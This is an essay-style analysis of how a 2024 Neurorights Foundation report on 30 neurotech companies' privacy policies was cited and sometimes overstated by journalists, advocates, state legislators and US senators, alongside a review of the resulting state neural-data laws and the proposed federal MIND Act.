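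The report found that 20 of the 30 companies may share personal information, but Neurotech Reports wrote that more than half the companies had policies allowing them to share neural data. The foundation's newsletter also replaced personal information with neural data and added sale, writing that 20 of the 30 companies kept the right to "share or sell the neurodata". The report supports neither change. It found two policies that implied sale, and its larger total of 26 came from a different count.

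News coverage of the launch emphasized the sale of data more than the evidence warranted. The health news site STAT (2024) reported that only one company placed meaningful restrictions on how it could use data or whether it could sell it. This seems to combine the access finding, which had one exception, with the sale finding, which had four. STAT also wrote that fewer than half of the companies "encrypt their data and de-identify users". More than half of the companies, 17, mentioned de-identification in their policies and only six mentioned encryption, but these figures don't measure what the companies did in practice.

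The New York Times covered Colorado's law on the same day in *Your Brain Waves Are Up for Sale* (Moens, 2024), which described technology companies' growing interest in neural data. The headline implies that a market in brain recordings already exists, a stronger claim than two policies implying some kind of sale can support.

Genser was more careful in a radio interview later that month, Science Friday's *New Products Collect Data From Your Brain. Where Does It Go?* (2024). Asked what the report had found, he described an "enormous gap" between global privacy standards and the rights users receive, and gave none of the three figures. The programme's introduction referred to the "potential sale" of brain data. But Genser also said that all these products download gigabytes to terabytes of data from each user. His own report had found that g.tec was an exception, and the report's claim about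 the amount of data was already doubtful.

He made a much stronger claim in a later podcast from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. In 29 of 30 cases, he said, companies had "carte blanche" and could transfer or sell the data. The exception he named was g.tec, whose Unicorn he described as the only product that kept recordings on the user's own device. But four companies in his own study state that they do not sell data, and at least three of them must be among the 29. The report also quotes a promise from FocusCalm similar to what he described for the Unicorn.

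Genser also told EFF that Muse talked about having downloaded "a hundred million hours" of neural data. The closest figure in the report is EMOTIV's 100 million minutes, or about 1.7 million hours, so he may have mixed up both the company and the unit.

The strongest version appeared in autumn 2024 on the cybersecurity news site The Record, in *Neural data privacy an emerging issue as California signs protections into law*, which was based largely on an interview with Yuste. According to the article, all but one of the companies "took possession" of users' brain data, and more than half sold it to unknown third parties. Nothing in the report supports the claim about sales. It most likely came from the finding that 20 companies may share personal information, with "may share" changed to "sold". The article paraphrases Yuste here, so the mistake could be his or the reporter's.

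Yuste added that the buyer could be anyone, even the Russian military, and that the user agreement would not bind a third party. This is a weakness of privacy policies, since the user has no contract with the recipient. But some policies in the study, such as Flowtime's and BrainAccess's, restrict recipients.

A similar claim was still circulating in September 2026. Huxiu's *科技巨头想收割你的大脑* (2026) ("Tech giants want to harvest your brain"), a Chinese republication of a feature on Yuste, opens with a summary stating that two companies have directly sold brain data. The report found only that two companies "imply that they sell data", and it did not establish that this data included brain recordings. Because the claim appears in the summary, an editor may have introduced the error. The summary correctly states that two-thirds of the companies can share data.

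Journalists introduced some of these errors, but the foundation's newsletter had already combined sharing with sale in the month of the launch, and Genser himself later did the same. Reporters who relied on the foundation's summaries without checking the report would have had little reason to doubt that companies were free to sell brain recordings.

### Replies from the companies

None of the companies in the study appears to have responded publicly to the report. The 11 that replied to the researchers did so before publication, mostly by sending product information or pointing to their websites. The report's description of its method includes no stage at which companies could see their scores and correct mistakes. Such a check might have settled some of the cases that the researchers resolved by assumption, as g.tec's email did for access.

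In *A Collaborative Approach to Neurotech Regulation*, an undated page that does not respond to the report, EMOTIV says that only "fully informed, consenting users" share data, and that it gathers and stores raw EEG with their explicit consent. This is a stronger assurance than a clause allowing disclosure in certain circumstances, but it depends on how well EMOTIV informs its users. In the policy that Genser and colleagues read, EMOTIV told users that EEG data was not personal information.

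An annual scorecard for the consumer market may give companies a more regular opportunity to respond. The Neurorights Foundation held a four-hour workshop to test and refine the scorecard in spring 2026, at a meeting whose 250 participants included company founders and investors. Damianos, by then the foundation's executive director, led the workshop.

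## How state legislators and US senators used the report

Five US states have passed laws on neural data since April 2024, but "Safeguarding Brain Data" had little visible influence on most of them. Only Vermont's legislative record is known to cite the report, and it did so nearly two years after publication. Three US senators also relied on the report in a 2025 letter to the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency. The Neurorights Foundation influenced the state laws more directly by proposing bills, advising on their wording and sending witnesses, which it began doing before the report existed.

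### Colorado and California

Colorado's bill started with Sean Pauzauskie, a neurologist who later became the foundation's medical director. Representative Cathy Kipp told a House committee that he brought her the bill in spring 2023 and arranged a meeting with Yuste and Genser, according to Law Week Colorado's *First in the Nation Bill Would Protect Coloradans' Biological and Neural Data*. The researchers did not start writing to companies until that August.

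Yuste, Genser and Damianos, who wrote the report, all testified for Colorado's HB24-1058. The Colorado House Committee on Judiciary's *Bill Summary for HB24-1058* (2024) lists Yuste and Genser among the witnesses in January 2024, and the Colorado Senate Committee on Business, Labor, & Technology's *Bill Summary for HB24-1058* (2024) lists Yuste and Damianos in March. These lists understate the Neurorights Foundation's presence because Yuste, its chair, appeared for his Columbia University centre in the House and for himself in the Senate. The foundation also worked with both chambers and the attorney general's office, according to its March 2024 newsletter.

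The state Senate passed the bill on 26 March 2024. The report is dated 1 April, and on 3 April Bloomberg Law's *Brain-Scanning Privacy Protections Get California Consideration* still described it as forthcoming. By then California and Minnesota were also considering bills, so the published report cannot have caused any of the three. The authors may have mentioned early results when they testified, but the committee summaries do not record what witnesses said.

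In California, the foundation was the official sponsor of Senate Bill (SB) 1223, meaning the outside group that promotes a bill with the legislator who introduces it. Senator Josh Becker introduced it in February 2024. Three official documents discussed the bill after the report's date, and none of them cites the report:

- the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1223 (Becker)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 16 April;
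- the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1223 (Becker)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 July;
- a staff memo to the state's privacy regulator by Mahoney (2024), in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*.

The two committee analyses dealt mainly with what machines might decode from the brain. The Assembly analysis, for example, described experiments that used fMRI scans to reconstruct images and stories. Of the supporters it quoted, only the campaign group Oakland Privacy based its argument on privacy policies. The group pointed to omissions by Neuralink and BrainCo but did not mention the 30-company study.

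After the governor signed the bill in September 2024, the Neurorights Foundation cited the report in a press release, *California Governor Gavin Newsom Signs the Nation's Strongest Neurorights Bill into Law* (2024), to explain why the law was needed. The foundation wrote that 29 of the 30 companies "appear to have unlimited access" to neural data. That claim is stronger than the report's finding of no "meaningful" limits.

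### Montana, Connecticut and Vermont

Montana's legislators could have used the report, since drafting of their bill, SB 163, began in August 2024, according to FastDemocracy's *Generally revise privacy laws related to biometric, genetic, and neural data*. The Montana Legislature's final text, *An Act Revising the Genetic Information Privacy Act* (2025), opens with nine findings but cites no study. One finding states that collecting neural data involves "the involuntary disclosure of information", and that people who consent to a narrow use are unlikely to know what they are sharing. Popular Science's *When technology can read your brain waves, who owns your thoughts?* quotes almost identical sentences from Colorado's bill. Montana's drafters probably took the wording from Colorado or from the foundation, which worked on both bills.

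Connecticut added neural data to its privacy law in June 2025. The Neurorights Foundation's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*, a briefing note for legislators, acknowledges that the foundation neither helped draft the bill nor campaigned for it, but claims some indirect credit because Connecticut was following California. The report has no known citation in Connecticut's debate.

On 20 February 2026, Pauzauskie and Ashley Collins, the foundation's legal adviser, testified on bill H.814 before the Vermont House health care committee. According to the transcript from Golden Dome VT (2026), Pauzauskie described the report in general terms and Collins gave its figures. She said that 29 of the 30 companies failed to protect neural data adequately, only one ruled out sharing data, and only three said they could not sell it. She then said that all but one could use the data "as they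 please", including by selling it.

Her conclusion contradicts her count of three companies that cannot sell data. The report counted four policies that rule out sale, and its figure of 29 for data access did not measure whether protection was adequate. Committee members asked about mind-reading, insurers and social media, but nobody asked how the report's numbers were produced. Representative Brian Cina, the bill's main advocate on the committee, asked for a copy of the report for the record, and Collins agreed to send one.

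Barnard (2026), in *H.814*, objected to parts of the bill on behalf of the Vermont Medical Society but called the House testimony about unregulated consumer products "compelling". She did not mention the report. The foundation's two witnesses, Collins (2026), in *Hearing on H.814*, and Pauzauskie (2026), in *H.814 Testimony*, did not use the report's figures in their written testimony to the Senate in April.

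Collins's advice on wording may have mattered more. She told the House committee that laws should avoid the term "cognitive liberty" because no treaty recognises such a right. An earlier text, the Vermont General Assembly's *H.814* (2026), listed cognitive liberty among Vermonters' rights. The final version, *An act relating to neurological rights* (2026), omits it and lists non-discrimination in neurotechnology, one of the five neurorights Collins had recommended to the committee.

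Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026) counted Vermont's as the fifth state law. Delaware's legislature had also passed a bill, but the governor had not yet signed it, and its outcome is unclear.

### What the laws require

Most of the states added neural data to an existing privacy law, so companies' duties depend on that law. In 2026, Vermont passed H.814, which lists rights, and S.71, a general privacy law that sets rules for companies.

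| Law | In force from | Nervous system signals covered | Main duties on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Brain, spinal cord and peripheral nerves, possibly only if used for identification | Get consent before processing |
| California | January 2025 | Brain, spinal cord and peripheral nerves | Give notice; delete data, stop selling it or limit its use when asked |
| Montana | October 2025 | Brain, spinal cord and peripheral nerves | Get express consent to collect, and further consent to sell or to share with a named third party; delete data when asked |
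| Connecticut | July 2026 | Brain and spinal cord only | Get consent before processing |
| Vermont, H.814 | May 2026 | Not defined | None |
| Vermont, S.71 | January 2028 | Neural data, as one kind of sensitive data | Get consent to process or sell; delete data when asked |

Some gaps in the 2024 policies would now be unlawful for companies these laws cover. Eight companies had policies that covered only their websites. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 44 (Umberg)* (2025) explains that a business must tell Californians what sensitive information it collects, why, for how long, and whether it sells or shares it. A headset maker cannot meet that duty with a website-only policy.

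Twenty-four companies, including the eight with web-only policies, did not mention selling data in their policies. In Montana and Connecticut, and in Vermont from 2028, a company that sells recordings without telling the user breaks the law, because it needs the user's consent. California lets a company sell an adult's data until that person objects. As Mahoney explains, Californians can also tell a company to use sensitive data only as needed for the service they requested, but the company does not have to limit its use until they do.

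Colorado protects "biological data", including neural data, only if a company uses or intends to use it for identification. A company that records EEG only to calculate a focus score could argue that the law does not apply. *Montana on the Brain* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, also finds Colorado's coverage unclear.

Montana's law looks the strictest, but read literally, it does not apply to a headband company that handles no genetic data. Its duties fall on an "entity", and the Montana Legislature kept the old definition of that word, which is an organisation that sells genetic tests to consumers or that collects, uses or analyses genetic data. A court might still apply the law to such a company because the findings are plainly about consumer brain devices, and Cooley assumes that the law covers them. A company facing a lawsuit would have good reason to cite the definition.

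Some state privacy laws also exempt smaller companies. SB 44 would have ended California's small-business exemption for makers of brain-computer interfaces and required them to delete neural data once it had served its purpose, but the bill failed in February 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB44*. Vermont's S.71 generally applies to companies that handle the sensitive data of at least 3,000 consumers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026). Vermont has about 650,000 residents, so many headset makers may fall below that threshold.

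The Future of Privacy Forum also notes that H.814 creates new rights but places no obligations on businesses, and that it does not define "neurotechnology". The law, which followed the only state hearing where the report is known to have been used, therefore does not require companies to change their privacy policies. Vermonters will instead get enforceable protection from S.71, which covers all kinds of personal data.

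The most important gap left in the new laws may be de-identified recordings. A company that removes names and email addresses, as Interaxon did, may still avoid the consent rules. Whether EEG can identify people is disputed, but Montana's legislature declared that neural data may be linked to an identifiable person. The new laws also do little about encryption, which only six of the 30 policies mentioned. Montana requires a "comprehensive security program" and Vermont requires "reasonable" safeguards, so companies still have wide discretion.

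### The senators' letter to the FTC

On 28 April 2025 Democratic Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey wrote to the chair of the FTC about brain-computer interfaces. Their letter, reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Schumer, Markey Call on FTC to Protect Consumers' Neural Data*, cites "a 2024 review" as finding that the vast majority of companies collect brain data with few limits and "reserve sweeping rights to share it". This was a loose summary, since only 20 of the 30 policies reserved any right to share personal information.

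Cantwell, too, had been in personal contact with the foundation before any citation of the report. In 2024 Yuste told The Record that she had added neural data to a draft privacy bill at his urging.

The senators asked the FTC to use several powers:

- Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The senators wanted an investigation into whether neurotechnology companies were breaking it.
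- Section 6(b) lets the FTC order companies to answer questions about their business, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. The senators wanted answers about data handling, data brokers and transfers abroad.
- Rulemaking would let the FTC set binding standards for the whole industry, including limits on using neural data to train AI.
- The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. The senators asked for strict enforcement.

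The senators also asked the FTC to clarify how its existing privacy standards apply to neural data, and to ensure that basic disclosure rules cover every kind of device, even when companies de-identify the data.

The Section 6(b) request suits the report's findings best, because an order from the FTC could compel companies to explain what they do with recordings. Their answers might show how many of the 24 companies that did not mention sale had ever sold any data. A Section 5 case would be harder to build on the report alone. A company deceives its customers if it sells recordings after promising not to, but a policy that does not mention sale makes no such promise.

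The senators asked for a reply within 30 days. When they announced a bill that September, they said they had received none.

### Implants in the letter and the coverage

In their letter, the senators name Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company, and ask for rules on implants as well as headbands. The 2024 report excluded implants, so its findings do not apply to them. Fierce Biotech's *Senators call for probe into brain-computer interfaces* pointed out that Neuralink was not in the study, and that health privacy law and clinical trial rules would cover the company's data.

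Michael Mager, chief executive of the implant maker Precision Neuroscience, made a similar objection to MedTech Dive. He welcomed scrutiny but asked lawmakers to distinguish loosely regulated consumer products from implants, which already face strict FDA requirements. This is a fair criticism of how the senators used the evidence, but it is compatible with common standards for both, which the Government Accountability Office, a research agency of Congress, had recommended in December 2024. A person with an implant might also use it to play games, and the protections for non-medical uses are less clear.

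Other coverage lost the distinction altogether. In *Brain Implant Companies Apparently Have an Extremely Dirty Secret*, Wilkins wrote on the technology site Futurism that the study had found most "brain implant companies" collected data with few limits. He also linked the finding to the "lucrative sale of data" to advertisers and AI companies. The study supports neither statement. The senators' letter made the first mistake easy because it was about brain-computer interfaces and named Neuralink in the paragraph after it cited the study.

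### The MIND Act

The three senators introduced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act (S. 2925), on 24 September 2025. It would order the FTC to study how existing law treats neural data, where it has gaps and what harms could follow, and then to report to Congress. According to Inside Privacy (2025), the White House science office would have 180 days after that report to issue guidance on the government's use of neurotechnology. Federal agencies could not use devices that handle neural data in ways inconsistent with the findings and guidance.

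The bill calls for a study and would place no new duties on companies that sell headsets. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sens. Cantwell, Schumer, Markey Introduce Legislation to Shield Americans' Brain Data* (2025) describes it as "establishing a federal standard", but the study could at most lead to one. The announcement does not cite the 2024 report. All three sponsors were in the Senate minority, and as of December 2026 it is unclear whether the bill has advanced since its introduction.

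### Whether neural data needs its own laws

Industry groups accepted the aim of the state bills but objected to their definitions. TechNet's *SB 1223 (Becker)* (2024), a letter written with two other trade groups, opposed covering the peripheral nerves. Every movement depends on those nerves, so the first version of California's bill might have classed data about how someone moves a mouse as "sensitive". It could also have covered safety systems that watch drivers' eyes for signs of fatigue. The trade groups also doubted that brain recordings would ever reveal complex thoughts.

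California's legislators partly accepted the first objection. They kept the peripheral nerves in their definition but excluded anything "inferred from nonneural information", such as pupil dilation or breathing rate. Connecticut went further and covered only the brain and spinal cord. That definition may exclude products such as Meta's wristband, which lets people control smart glasses with small hand movements. Pauzauskie showed the wristband to Vermont's legislators as an example of neurotechnology.

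Other critics think the laws cover too little. Magee and colleagues argue for protecting any bodily data that companies use to infer mental states. Eye movements, heart rate and voice can suggest a person's mood, and a company barred from using EEG could use these instead. The MIND Act is similarly broad, since it would also require the FTC to study "other related data" of this kind.

The foundation opposes the broader approach in state laws. It argues in a briefing note that other sensor data is much less sensitive and that each type has its own industry ready to fight regulation, whereas neural data bills pass almost unanimously. California's bill passed 38–0 and 76–0, which supports the political part of the argument, but nearly unanimous support may also show that a bill puts little burden on most companies. The claim about sensitivity is doubtful for current headbands, whose recordings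 may reveal less about a person than years of location data or search history.

Doctors and business lawyers had more practical complaints. Barnard warned that H.814's undefined rights might apply to ordinary hospital brain scans, duplicate health privacy law and expose doctors to lawsuits. She asked legislators to drop the list of rights or limit it to unregulated consumer products. They did neither, but told an advisory council to propose definitions by January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (2026) warned of a patchwork of state laws that variously treat neural data as health, biometric, genetic or employment data. The law firm added that companies could build the basic requirements, such as notice, consent and deletion, into their existing privacy programmes because they were already familiar.

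Supporters reply that waiting for a perfect law leaves people unprotected. Cina told his committee that Vermont could take an imperfect first step and other states would build on it. Genser agrees that states should not have to handle the issue piecemeal and has called on Congress to pass a law on neural data. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, supports the MIND Act as an interim measure but would prefer a federal privacy law covering all personal data.

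The 2024 report supports Crawford's position more than the idea that brain data needs its own law. Most of the failures it found, such as vague retention periods, missing deletion rights and broad sharing clauses, are common in privacy policies of all kinds, and a general law could address them. Older legal terms such as "biometric" may not cover brain recordings, but California, Connecticut and Vermont's S.71 addressed this by adding neural data to the sensitive categories in a general privacy law.
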